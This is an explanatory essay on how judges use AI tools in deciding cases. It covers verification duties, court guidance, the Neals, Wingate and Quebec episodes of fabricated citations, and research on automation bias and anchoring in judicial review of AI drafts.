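*Ross v. United States* (D.C. Court of Appeals, 2025) is about common knowledge rather than language. Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for over an hour on a 98°F (about 37°C) day, with the windows slightly open. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Niya Ross v. United States*, the prosecution had no evidence of the temperature inside the car or of symptoms of heat distress in the dog. It relied on the general belief that hot cars are dangerous for dogs.

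The appeal court voted two to one to overturn the conviction. Judge Shanker wrote for the majority that the government must prove a crime with evidence, "not with appeals to common knowledge". Judge Deahl disagreed, and used ChatGPT as a stand-in for common sense. According to Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025), his dissent described how ChatGPT could distinguish the danger to a dog in a hot car from the danger to one left outside on a cold day. Deahl reasoned that the trial judge could therefore do so too.

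The National Law Review notes that the majority also used ChatGPT to support its argument. Since both sides of a divided court could do this, its answers seem to depend on what each side asks. Judge Howard agreed with the majority and wrote separately about the benefits and risks of AI for judges. None of this changed the outcome of the case, which depended on whether the evidence was sufficient.

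Deahl's method is weaker than Newsom's. A model's correct answer about hot cars shows that the information was somewhere in its training text, which includes veterinary advice. The same model can also give the melting point of lead, which very few people know. Its correct answers are therefore a poor test of what everyone knows, though its training text is reasonable evidence of how people use words. Deahl's comparison with a cold day helps him only a little, since a vet could make the same distinction.

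He may still have been right about the dog, because plenty of people know that a closed car heats up quickly in the sun. But he could have made that argument without ChatGPT. A judge who is sure that something is common knowledge has little reason to ask a chatbot, and one who is unsure probably shouldn't treat it as common knowledge in a criminal trial.

### Does switching off the web keep outside facts out?

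Rose reports that approved AI tools in England must have web access disabled. This keeps out some facts, so a judge who asks such a tool about the builder can't get last week's customer reviews or a news story about the dispute. The model's training text probably contains little or nothing about an ordinary builder either, which makes disabling web access a fairly good safeguard against outside facts about the people in a case.

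Blocking a chatbot's web search does little to keep out general facts that are not in evidence. According to van Duin and Rietveld, ChatGPT had no web search when the Gelderland judge used it, yet it supplied the lifespan of solar panels. A language model can produce such facts from patterns learned from its training text. A web search might even have helped, because the answer could have come with a link for the judge and the parties to check.

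A tool limited to the case file has the same weakness. Suppose the judge in the roof case uploads every document and asks an approved tool to explain, from those documents alone, how the water got in. It replies that the surveyor measured a 15 mm gap in the metal strip, citing page 4 of the report, and that a gap of this size lets in driving rain. Page 4 gives the measurement, but nobody has given evidence about how large a gap must be to let rain in. That fact came from the model's training, and it connects the builder's work to the damage.

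Van Duin and Rietveld describe tools that draw on a closed collection as basing their content only on that data. That is the aim, but a model told to use only the file still has the knowledge it learned in training. A court could not sensibly remove all of that knowledge, because the tool needs some of it to recognise that "flashing" in the surveyor's report and "the metal strip" in the homeowner's statement are the same thing.

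When a judge uses AI to find information in a supplied document, Quebec's courts require her to check it systematically against the source. This works only if she checks that page 4 supports the whole sentence, not just that it mentions a gap. She could make the task easier by asking the tool to quote the passage that supports each step. The claim about driving rain would then have no quotation beside it, and she would know to ask the surveyor.

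A judge without AI can make the same mistake. She might assume from her own experience, as most people would, that a 15 mm gap lets in rain. But she can usually recognise her assumption if someone asks, whereas an AI answer can mix it with facts from the file and present both with the same authority.

### Telling the parties

A judge who has already obtained an outside fact can tell both sides and invite them to comment. This ends the secrecy and sometimes solves the rest of the problem. If the judge in Gelderland had sent the parties the figure of 27.5 years and both had accepted it, the lifespan would have become an agreed fact, and it would hardly have mattered that a chatbot had suggested it. If one side had objected, it could have filed the manufacturer's warranty.

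The parties need something they can challenge. Van Duin and Rietveld argue that inviting comment on an untraceable figure effectively asks people to respond to a random amount. Giving the parties the judge's exact question, the chatbot version and the full answer would help, but they would still have no source for the figure. They can question a surveyor about how he measured the gap, but asking a chatbot to explain its answer only produces more generated text.

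Inviting comment can also reverse the burden of proof. Normally the person who claims compensation has to prove the loss. If the owner of the solar panels gives no evidence about how long they last, and the judge then proposes 27.5 years, the neighbours have to find evidence against a number that nobody has proved. In a small claim, an expert could cost more than the sum at stake, so the neighbours may simply accept the number. McKoski also points out that any fact a judge introduces will help one side and hurt the other, so it can make the judge look partial. And the judge has already seen the figure, which may anchor the decision whatever the parties say.

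A judge can avoid most of these problems by asking the parties for the information instead of looking it up. Under Formal Opinion 478, judges should preferably do this where the parties can supply the information, according to *ABA issues ethical guidance on when judges should use the internet* on the legal research site beSpacific. The judge in the roof case could write to both sides, asking how long this type of metal strip normally lasts and giving them two weeks to send evidence. The builder could then explain what material he used, and the homeowner could ask the surveyor. This would take longer than asking a chatbot, but an email would often be enough.

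If neither side can answer, the judge may use a chatbot to look for a published source, but should then put the source itself to the parties. If she finds none, the burden of proof decides the point. In a criminal case like *Ross*, she should be more reluctant to ask the parties at all, because a question about the temperature inside the car could prompt the prosecution to supply evidence it had failed to present.

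## Who answers when the AI is wrong

If the judge in the roof case finds against the builder because she believed the chatbot's false claim that a properly fitted metal strip lasts for decades, she is responsible for the mistake under nearly all court guidance. A responsibility clause makes a judge personally answerable for everything issued in her name, including AI output. It usually comes with a verification duty, which requires her to check that output against its sources before relying on it.

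### Three responsibility clauses

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary holds judges "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". Judges must check any information from an AI tool before using it, and should discuss with their clerks and assistants their use of AI. The October 2026 Position Statement sets a stricter rule, under which the judge must review, verify and approve every output. Rose quotes its reminder that the judge "remains fully accountable". Read literally, the rule covers even output that is slow to verify, such as an AI transcript of a three-hour hearing, which a judge would have to check against the full recording.

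Quebec's courts say the judge is responsible for the legal reasoning, the content of the decision, the facts, the citations and the consequences of using the AI tool. They add that nobody may blame an error on the tool. The judge is therefore responsible for an error whatever its cause, including a citation to a case that doesn't exist, whether it came from a chatbot, a clerk or a bad memory. It is also much easier to prove that a citation is false than that a judge delegated a decision to AI.

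The interim guidance that the US federal judiciary circulated in July 2025 spreads responsibility more widely than the English and Quebec clauses, which don't mention the people who choose the tools. According to a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), it recommends that users independently verify all AI output, and reminds both users and "those who approve the use of AI" that they are accountable for work done with its help. An official who approved a faulty research tool would therefore share responsibility with the judge who relied on it, though the letter doesn't explain what that would mean in practice, and the guidance only makes recommendations. In England, staff who use AI on a government laptop need approval from a manager in the courts service, but the English guidance doesn't hold that manager accountable.

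### Five levels of checking

A duty to verify can mean anything from a one-minute search to a day's work. Take the paragraph in the AI draft that rejects the builder's argument about coming back to mend the roof himself. Imagine that it cites an appeal ruling, quotes a sentence from it, and concludes that the homeowner was free to hire another firm because he ignored two emails. The judge can check it at five levels:

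1. **Does the ruling exist?** She can look up the citation in a legal database.
2. **Is the quotation exact?** She can open the ruling and search for the words.
3. **Does the ruling support the point?** She has to read enough of it to know what the court decided. The quoted sentence might come from a dissenting judge, or from a summary of the losing side's argument.
4. **Did the draft leave out anything important?** A later ruling may have narrowed the rule, or the builder may have telephoned instead of replying by email. To find out, she has to go back to the law and the file.
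5. **Is the inference sound?** Even if every statement is true, ignoring two emails in one week may not amount to refusing to do the repair. She has to decide that herself.

A clerk or ordinary software can check whether a ruling exists and contains the quoted words. Finding out what the ruling decided takes legal training and some reading. To find omissions and test the inference, the judge has to do most of the work she would have done without AI.

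The table gives an illustrative time budget. It assumes she would need three hours to write the whole judgment herself. With AI, she spends fifteen minutes dictating and fifteen reading the draft, which appears to save two and a half hours. The draft cites five authorities and contains ten quotations.

| Check | Work | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Five authorities, one minute each | 5 |
| Exact quotation | Ten quotations, two minutes each | 20 |
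| Support | Five authorities, eight minutes each | 40 |
| Omissions | Rereading the file and her notes, searching for later law | 60 |
| Inference | Working through each disputed point | 30 |
| Total | | 155 |

On these figures, the judgment takes five minutes longer with AI, and Quebec's guidelines acknowledge that this can happen. The result depends most on the hour spent checking for omissions. A judge who heard the case yesterday might need only twenty minutes for that check and would finish thirty-five minutes sooner with AI. A judge who returns to the file after six weeks might need two hours.

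If the judge confirms only that the authorities exist and the quotations are exact, she spends 25 minutes checking and still saves more than two hours. These checks also catch the errors most likely to embarrass her, because a journalist can find an invented case far more easily than an overlooked phone call. A busy judge therefore has a good reason to do the quick checks and skip the slow ones, even though the slow ones are more likely to change who wins.

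### The Neals and Wingate orders

Two American orders from 2025 failed even the quick checks. On 30 June, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of errors in his opinion. Charles Grassley, chairman of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, repeated the list in a letter asking the judge to explain the errors (Grassley (2025)). The opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and it reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. It also attributed to the defendants two statements that the investors had not accused them of making, including that CorMedix had "all necessary controls and processes" in place for approval.

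The misquoted decisions were real, so someone had to read them to find the errors, not just look up their citations. The reversed outcomes were serious because they made precedents that supported the company appear to support the investors. The invented statements may have been worse, since a securities case usually depends on exactly what a company told the market.

Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers wrote. In October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research without permission or disclosure, against the rules of his chambers and the law school. The draft had then gone onto the public docket by mistake, before the usual review and citation checks. His ban on generative AI had been oral, so he put it in writing, and he also strengthened the review process. He called the experience "unforeseeable", which is hard to accept because he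 had already banned the practice that caused it.

His replacement opinion in August again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Grassley complained that it never mentioned the withdrawn version, but Neals pointed to a footnote stating that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote did not mention that the draft contained false quotations or that ChatGPT was involved.

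On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked enforcement of a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the law, and cited sworn declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. The state's lawyers objected, and he replaced the order three days after issuing it. He then called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them. In a letter, Grassley (2025) contrasted this with another case assigned to Wingate, in which a lawyer suspected of using AI had to explain false citations under oath.

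After that letter, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to combine public information from the docket, and that the draft went out without its final review. By "clerical", he meant that his chambers had failed to confirm some information, not that the core legal reasoning or the result was wrong. That is a reasonable description of a misspelt name, but it doesn't fit the four declarations, because a court normally needs evidence of harm before it blocks a law, and the parties usually supply that evidence in declarations.

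A second law clerk must now review every draft before Wingate sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. The printed copies guard against invented cases, but the errors Grassley listed concerned the parties, the evidence and the statute. Only the second clerk is likely to catch those errors, and only if they compare the draft with the file.

Both judges say, in almost the same words, that the order was an early draft that had not gone through the standard review and should never have been docketed. Neither says in his letter whether he had read the order before it took effect. That matters more than which chatbot the staff used. If a judge had already settled the reasons and someone uploaded the wrong file, the mistake was administrative. But if he hadn't yet considered the draft, the parties received an order whose reasons no judge had adopted.

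### The Quebec fraud judgment

In March 2026 the Montreal newspaper La Presse reported similar doubts about a much larger case, a commercial fraud dispute in which the Superior Court of Québec had awarded more than $120 million. National's *Where's the source for this?* reports that the defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that do not exist. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved.

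The Supreme Court of Canada publishes its decisions online, so if the allegation is correct, a check of a few minutes would have exposed the problem. Evidently nobody made that check before the judgment came out, even though the claim was large.

The four Quebec courts adopted their joint guidelines five months later. Under their responsibility clause, the judge would be responsible for the citations whether or not a chatbot had produced them. But the clause doesn't settle what the Court of Appeal should do about the $120 million. False authorities don't disprove the fraud, and the appeal judges could find that real ones support the same result, as the South African judge did in *FJL v TGO*. Meanwhile, both sides will have paid lawyers, the defendants to expose the mistake and the plaintiffs to defend a judgment whose citations they didn't write.

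### Correction, appeal and discipline

When someone notices an error quickly, the judge usually corrects it. Neals and Wingate both replaced their orders and removed the faulty versions from public view so that nobody would rely on them, but this also made it harder for the public to see what had gone wrong. They could have prevented reliance just as well by leaving the originals on the docket with "withdrawn" stamped on every page.

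An appeal can change the result for the parties but has little effect on the judge. News From The States reported that Mississippi appealed Wingate's orders to the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, and that the court's judges could also have asked him to explain the errors.

Federal judges are unlikely to be disciplined for AI errors. Lawyers who sign a document in federal court certify under a procedural rule, Rule 11, that it has a basis in fact and law. No such rule applies to judges, as the law professor Christina Frohock points out in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*. Bruce Green, a legal ethics scholar at Fordham University, thinks that a judge who cites nonexistent decisions breaches the duty to be competent and diligent, whatever the cause. But he considered it "highly unlikely" that a federal judge would be sanctioned for one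 such incident.

A misconduct complaint against a federal judge goes first to the chief judge of the circuit, who can dismiss it after an initial review. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes the December 2025 dismissal of a Justice Department complaint about a judge's remarks on whether the government would obey court orders. The chief judge may also close a complaint because the judge has already corrected the problem, and both Neals and Wingate could point to their new procedures. Federal judges serve for life, and only Congress can remove them.

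State judges are more exposed, because most states have a commission that disciplines them. In November 2026 the New York state senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill that would treat "fabricated legal authority" in a judge's order as misconduct. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how much the judge was to blame, whether the fabrication affected the outcome and whether to impose a sanction, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Hinchey hopes to pass the bill in 2027.

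The bill would give judges a stronger reason to check that the authorities they cite exist, which is the easiest check to make. As the newspaper describes it, the bill covers nonexistent statutes and case law. It might not cover a false quotation from a real case, an outcome reported as its opposite or an invented witness, so much of what went wrong in the Neals and Wingate orders could fall outside it. But if a wider offence exposed judges to discipline for misreading a real case, every losing party would have grounds for a complaint, and judges might start deciding cases with the commission in mind.

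Green suggested that public embarrassment had probably taught the two federal judges their lesson. It may well have, since a senator and the national press had named them both. But most judges handle cases that no reporter follows, so they have much less reason to fear embarrassment.

A litigant normally cannot recover the loss from the judge either. Judges in the United States, England and Canada have broad immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied it even to a judge who had approved, without a hearing, a mother's request to sterilise her fifteen-year-old daughter. The same immunity would plainly cover a judge who failed to check a citation. There is a good reason for this immunity, because without it a judge might be tempted to favour whichever side could better afford to sue. But it means a judge who is "fully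 accountable" for AI output will almost never pay for the damage it does. In some countries, the public pays instead. Spain's constitution, for example, entitles people to compensation from the state for harm caused by judicial error.

### When nobody finds the error

If nobody notices a mistake, the party it harmed bears the loss. Suppose the builder telephoned the homeowner to offer a repair, but the AI draft of the judgment left this out. The builder might lose more than a thousand pounds and believe the judge had considered the call and found it unimportant. The homeowner has no reason to correct the judgment, and may not realise anything is missing.

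A company's lawyers and a state attorney general's office exposed the errors in the American orders. Both had lost, so they had a reason to read the orders closely, and both had the staff to check them. A builder who represents himself in a £9,000 dispute has the same reason but probably no legal database and little idea of what to look for. Leaving detection to the losing side therefore protects large companies and governments much better than ordinary litigants. It also distorts what courts know about the problem because, as National notes, counts of fictitious citations include only those that somebody caught and wrote about.

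An error can also harm people outside the case. The CorMedix opinion had been public for only about three weeks when the defence lawyers wrote to Neals, but according to The Washington Times (2025), other litigants had already cited it as precedent. If nobody had complained, its false accounts of earlier rulings could have gone on influencing judges who never used AI.

### Do responsibility clauses protect litigants?

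Responsibility clauses do protect litigants in one important way, by ruling out the excuse that the computer did it. The builder can direct his appeal or complaint at a named person who had the power to decide his case, without having to learn how a language model works. In remarks published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley similarly argued that a judge can't excuse a bad order by blaming an intern, just as a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. A judge who knows this has a reason to check the draft, or not to use the chatbot if she has no time to check it.

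Shared responsibility can also leave nobody responsible. If the judge could blame the court's technology department, and the department could blame the software company, the builder might get apologies from all three but no explanation. Companies already protect themselves with notices that AI can make mistakes, which National compares to fine print.

The argument against the clauses is that they assume judges have more control than many do. In New York and England, someone else decides which AI tools judges may use. A judge can't inspect the model or measure its error rate, and she rarely chooses her caseload. She can refuse to use a chatbot, but avoiding AI altogether is becoming difficult. Even Neals, who bans generative AI for research and drafting, notes that common research tools now have built-in AI that users can't avoid. The citation checkers in his and Wingate's chambers also contain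 AI, so law clerks have to verify those tools as well as their own work.

A strict verification clause can benefit the court more than the litigant. A court may save time by introducing an AI tool, then require judges to verify everything it produces without giving them extra hours to do so. If a judge does only the quick checks and misses an error, she has broken the rule, while the court has followed its policy. Careful reviewers also miss errors, so even a judge who did every check could be blamed for a fault in the tool.

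This is a good objection to making the judge the only person responsible, but it doesn't justify releasing her from responsibility, because the builder is entitled to a decision from her and she signed it. A court that supplies an AI tool could also take on its own duties to test the tool on realistic cases, publish how often it fails, and allow time for checking when setting judges' workloads.

The Superior Court of Québec did some of this in its pilot by requiring judges to treat every answer as a starting point and testing each of its nine tools with ten questions. That is more testing than most courts have reported, but ten questions can't reveal much about rare errors. A tool that gave a wrong answer one time in fifty would pass a ten-question test without a mistake about four times in five, yet a judge who used it every day would regularly get wrong answers.

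Courts are also the only ones who can deal with a fault that affects many cases. Suppose that for three months an approved tool has left the last sentence of long witness statements out of its summaries. The judge in the roof case might eventually discover this in her own file, but she cannot tell which other judges relied on similar summaries. A court that kept usage logs could find those cases and write to the parties, including those who never suspected a mistake.

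## Whether a judge's review of AI output is independent

Every rule that leaves the decision to a human assumes that a judge can read an AI system's answer and still reach her own. If she can't, then by checking and signing a draft she takes responsibility for a decision she didn't fully make. Judges who use AI generally trust themselves to remain independent. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) quotes American judges who use it to help draft rulings and orders. All said that they do not rely on AI to decide how they will rule, and that a draft gives them a starting point to edit, much like a template for a routine order. The comparison is imperfect, because a template usually leaves the outcome blank, while an AI draft can name a winner and explain why.

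Judges can't easily tell whether their review of an AI draft was independent. A judge will remember agreeing with the draft whether it persuaded them or they would have reached the same result alone. Researchers can separate these two cases experimentally by showing a draft or a figure to some judges and withholding it from others.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, or against contrary evidence. In the roof case, an AI tool might report that the homeowner first photographed the damp on 20 November, after the installer's visit, when the photograph in the file is dated 10 November. A judge shows automation bias by not opening the photograph because the tool is usually right, or by opening it and assuming that the camera's clock was wrong.

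The first figure or draft a judge sees can still influence her when she intends to decide afresh, an effect called anchoring. Suppose she has to estimate what a builder would have spent on a repair if the homeowner had let him come back. An AI tool gives a figure of £1,000. She thinks about the labour involved, rejects the figure as too low and settles on £1,300. If she would have chosen £1,600 without seeing the tool's answer, that answer lowered her estimate by £300, even though she considered it and disagreed.

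A duty to verify AI output helps counter automation bias, because a judge who opens the photograph and believes what she sees will correct the date. It does much less to counter anchoring. No document in the file contains the right price for a repair that the builder never made, so the judge can check the £1,000 figure only against her own estimate, which the figure has already influenced.

### Anchors in awards and sentences

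Psychologists and lawyers were studying anchoring in judges long before chatbots. In an experiment published in 2001, the law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich asked judges how much they would award an injured plaintiff. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for falling below the $75,000 minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit. The motion had no merit, since the plaintiff had clearly lost more than that. In a passage quoted by Above the Law, a legal news site, the researchers report that the 66 judges who never saw the motion would have awarded $1.25 million on average. Ruling on the motion lowered the average to $882,000 among the other 50 judges, a 29% drop, even though the $75,000 minimum had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injuries.

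*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three studies in which experienced legal professionals received a suggested sentence before giving their own. The suggestion came from an irrelevant source in the first study, was described to participants as random in the second, and came from dice they threw themselves in the third. In all three, their sentences moved towards the suggestion. A warning that an AI tool's figure may be unreliable is therefore unlikely to stop it from influencing a judge, since these participants were influenced by figures they knew were worthless.

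Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie later tested more ordinary anchors on judges, including a legal cap on damages and an award mentioned on a court television show.

Short hypothetical cases may exaggerate the effect of an anchor, because a judge with few facts has little else to go on. *Judges in the Lab* used a more realistic task. In it, 299 judges from seven countries spent up to 55 minutes on the appeal of an international criminal case, with briefs, a trial judgment, a statute and a precedent. The researchers randomly varied several things, including whether the judge saw a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor. They could barely detect any effect of the precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the anchor and of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Because the precedent's effect was so weak, this comparison doesn't by itself show that the anchor's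 effect was large.

A meta-analysis combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. According to Palo Alto University's summary, the average effect in studies with a control group was 0.58 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw a high anchor would give a higher figure than about 72% of people who saw none. The researchers found some evidence of publication bias. Studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, so the true effect could be smaller.

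Some anchoring research has failed to replicate, but that research concerned numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records two large, preregistered attempts to show that such numbers can influence people's estimates, and both failed. A judge can see the number in a draft award, and researchers have repeatedly reproduced the effect of visible numbers.

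None of these experiments used AI, and nearly all of them measured numerical judgments, while most of what a judge decides in the roof case isn't numerical. A draft that blames the installer could well anchor her view of the cause, but these studies are poor evidence of how strong that effect would be.

### A draft award of £80,000

A judge has to put a value on the pain and lost enjoyment of a woman who can no longer use two of her fingers. Working alone, the judge would award £50,000. An AI draft proposes £80,000. The judge finds this excessive and reduces it until it begins to look reasonable, at £60,000.

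Her award can be written as a simple formula:

final award = own figure + pull × (draft figure − own figure)

Here the pull is one third, since £50,000 + ⅓ × £30,000 = £60,000. With no pull she would award £50,000, and with a pull of one half, £65,000. She believes she has been properly sceptical because she cut the draft's figure by a quarter, but the defendant pays £10,000 more than if she had never seen the draft.

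A pull of one third is realistic, based on the little evidence available. In the 2001 experiment, the average award fell from $1.25 million by $368,000, which is 31% of the distance to $75,000. The comparison is rough because the $75,000 was a legal threshold, not a proposed award, and because some judges may have ignored it while others did not, which an average would not show.

The shift might also be an improvement. If the draft reached £80,000 partly by including £15,000 for future distress that the judge had overlooked, she should raise her figure, and £60,000 would be too low. Anchoring is the part of the change that no reason explains, and the final figure doesn't show how large that part is. She can estimate it better by valuing each item separately. She might then accept the £15,000, find nothing to justify the rest and award £65,000.

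Some judges award too much and others too little, and across many cases these errors partly cancel out. But if every judge in a court sees drafts from the same AI system, and that system suggests awards that are too high, the errors are all in the same direction. An extra £10,000 in each of 200 cases would move £2 million from defendants to claimants, although each award would look like an individual judge's considered choice.

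### Judges often override risk scores

Risk scores have so far changed bail and sentencing less than one would expect if judges simply followed them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on these tools, most of it American, and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools' recommendations.

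Judges have some reason to override pretrial risk tools. In one systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of prediction. Given two defendants picked at random, one who later got into trouble and one who did not, a tool with those scores would rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A judge also sees things that the tool does not, such as remorse, but she may equally be responding to a defendant's manner or her own tiredness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only limited evidence about when overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse.

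Overrides are evidence that judges don't defer to whatever a computer produces, but a judge who overrides an output may still be influenced by it. The judge who cut £80,000 to £60,000 overrode the draft, and a researcher who recorded only whether she accepted its figure would have counted her as independent, even if the draft had influenced her. A small average effect can also hide larger effects on individual judges, if a score makes some harsher and others more lenient.

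An AI draft is also harder to override than a score. A judge can reject a score by passing a different sentence, and she would have had to give reasons for her sentence either way. To reject a ten-page draft, she has to write a replacement, often late in the day with another case waiting.

### Law students and the Los Angeles default judgments

Language models give explanations with their recommendations, so experiments in which people review both are more relevant. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review on debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A court may give a default judgment when the defendant never responds, which happens in most debt cases there. Nobody argues the defendant's side, so a claim with a fatal defect succeeds unless the court notices the defect.

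Unaided review was a low baseline. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. When the researchers audited 188 cases that had ended in default judgment, they found that 4% should have failed, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, such as whether the creditor sued within four years of the last payment, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gives a short explanation and quotes the supporting passage from the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. A random half had the assistant.

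Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, a relative improvement of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster. The gain was largest when the answer was in a long file. Of the 18 cases with a mismatch that should have reduced the award, students with the assistant caught 17 and those without it caught 11.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements they did slightly better than the assistant did alone, which they could not have done by simply accepting every recommendation, though this difference was not statistically significant. But Worledge and colleagues also found cases in which students followed a wrong recommendation on a point that students working alone got right. These cases were few for any one requirement but occurred across the requirements. When the creditor had failed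 to prove the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 12 of 19 defects and students without it caught 13.

On these figures, a court that cared only about its total number of errors should use the assistant. Knowing that the assistant helped other debtors may not console one who loses because a reviewer trusted its wrong recommendation, but the present system fails more debtors.

The experiment resembles the court's work in that the files were real, the training followed the court's practice, and Los Angeles is considering giving this work to law clerks, a job that many law graduates take. But the students were new to debt cases, had a checklist that the court's staff do not use in that form, and had more than twice the usual time. The court's attorneys might catch more of the assistant's mistakes because they have more experience, or fewer because they have only four minutes.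 The experiment is much less like a judge deciding the roof case, because each requirement had a yes-or-no answer that a reader could find in the file, and nobody had to choose between two witnesses or settle on a figure. It is therefore good evidence about automation bias but almost none about anchoring.

How the assistant presented its answers probably matters too. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations, while explanations that pointed to checkable evidence could reduce this effect. A draft judgment is largely a free-form explanation. Two pages of fluent reasons for blaming the installer may make a judge less critical than a bare answer would, unless each step cites a page she can check.

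### Better work and independent work

Law professors at the University of Minnesota tested how using AI affects people's own reasoning afterwards. About 100 law students summarised legal materials, applied them to a client's problem and revised the memo. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other only for the final edit, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. The law school's own account, in *Research Insights*, reports that the students who began with AI produced work on the legal materials that was 50% to 70% better. Those students also did better on the analysis, for which neither group had AI.

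The school takes this as a sign that early use of AI strengthened independent reasoning. It may have helped students reason better, as a good summary of the law would help anyone, but a high mark doesn't show that the reasoning was independent. A student who has read Gemini's account of the law will probably organise the analysis around the points it emphasised, and will do well if those were the right ones. That is a good result for a client, but a litigant is entitled to the judge's own view of the case and so has more reason to ask where the emphasis came from.

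In the final stage, everyone revised their memos with AI, which is closer to a judge writing her reasons and then asking AI to improve them. Weak memos often got better, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Part of that pattern could be chance, because very high first scores often reflect some luck and tend to fall on any second marking. Still, experienced judges are likely to start with strong drafts, and they should not assume that a smoother revision is an improvement.

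How the tool presents a document also affects the judge's review. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI summaries, AI highlighting or neither. Highlighting cut the time they needed by about 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting also keeps the original text in front of the judge, so she can check any unmarked sentence. She might still skim past it, though, and highlighting, like summarizing, involves a choice about what is relevant.

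Lawyers' AI tools keep improving. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, deepened the analysis in law students' work, and that a tool connected to a legal database did not add hallucinations. Better output contains fewer errors, so accepting it unchecked does less harm. But it also makes checking feel less worthwhile, and the remaining errors are likely to be the hardest to see.

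### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

In the largest experiment with working judges, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) enrolled 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to Pakistani statutes and case law. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the assistant with training in how to use it for judicial work, 180 to receive it with a general course on law and technology, and 182 to take the general course without it. The judges each issued an average of 115 decisions a month.

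Districts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases, with an increase of 6.3% where about a fifth of judges had been in the first trained group. Appeals per thousand resolved cases did not rise. Mehmood and colleagues also used a GPT model to pick the better of two judgments by the same judge, one written before the experiment and one after. The model picked the later judgment 59% of the time for the trained judges with JudgeGPT and 42% for the control group. A language model might favour prose that another language model helped to write, but when two Pakistani lawyers marked a sample, their choices matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's.

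Nearly 60% of the judges' prompts in the chat logs were requests for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked for something much closer to the decision, such as an assessment of the right outcome, the reasoning, or an order written with little input from the judge. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is probably a fair description of most of its use, but much of that last fifth would conflict with almost every guidance document. The logs can't show whether the judge adopted, challenged or discarded the answer.

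Appeals are a poor test of whether the judges stayed independent. Losing parties appeal when they think the result is wrong and can afford to challenge it, and they could not know what a judge had typed. The appeal figures also cover only the first nine months or so and only challenges within the trial courts. Reversals by higher courts will take years to appear. The researchers did not give judges deliberately wrong answers to see who noticed, or compare the awards of judges who had seen different figures. Their results are good evidence that AI can help an overloaded court finish more cases without obvious damage, but they do not establish whether the decisions reflect the judges' own judgment.

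### Deciding first

A judge can address anchoring directly by forming and recording her own view before she sees the AI's output. Quebec's courts ask for this in the seventh step of their grid, and their guidelines list "cognitive anchoring" (in translation) among the risks that a technologically competent judge should recognise.

The judge with the injury claim could comply in a few minutes by writing down £50,000, her main reasons and the date. When the draft then proposes £80,000, she can compare it with her own figure. She can still change her mind, but she will know that she is doing so and can ask why. The note also protects her from misremembering, because someone who ends at £60,000 can easily come to believe she had roughly that figure in mind all along. The grid doesn't specify what the trace should contain or require her to show it to anyone, so it is mainly useful to the judge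 herself.

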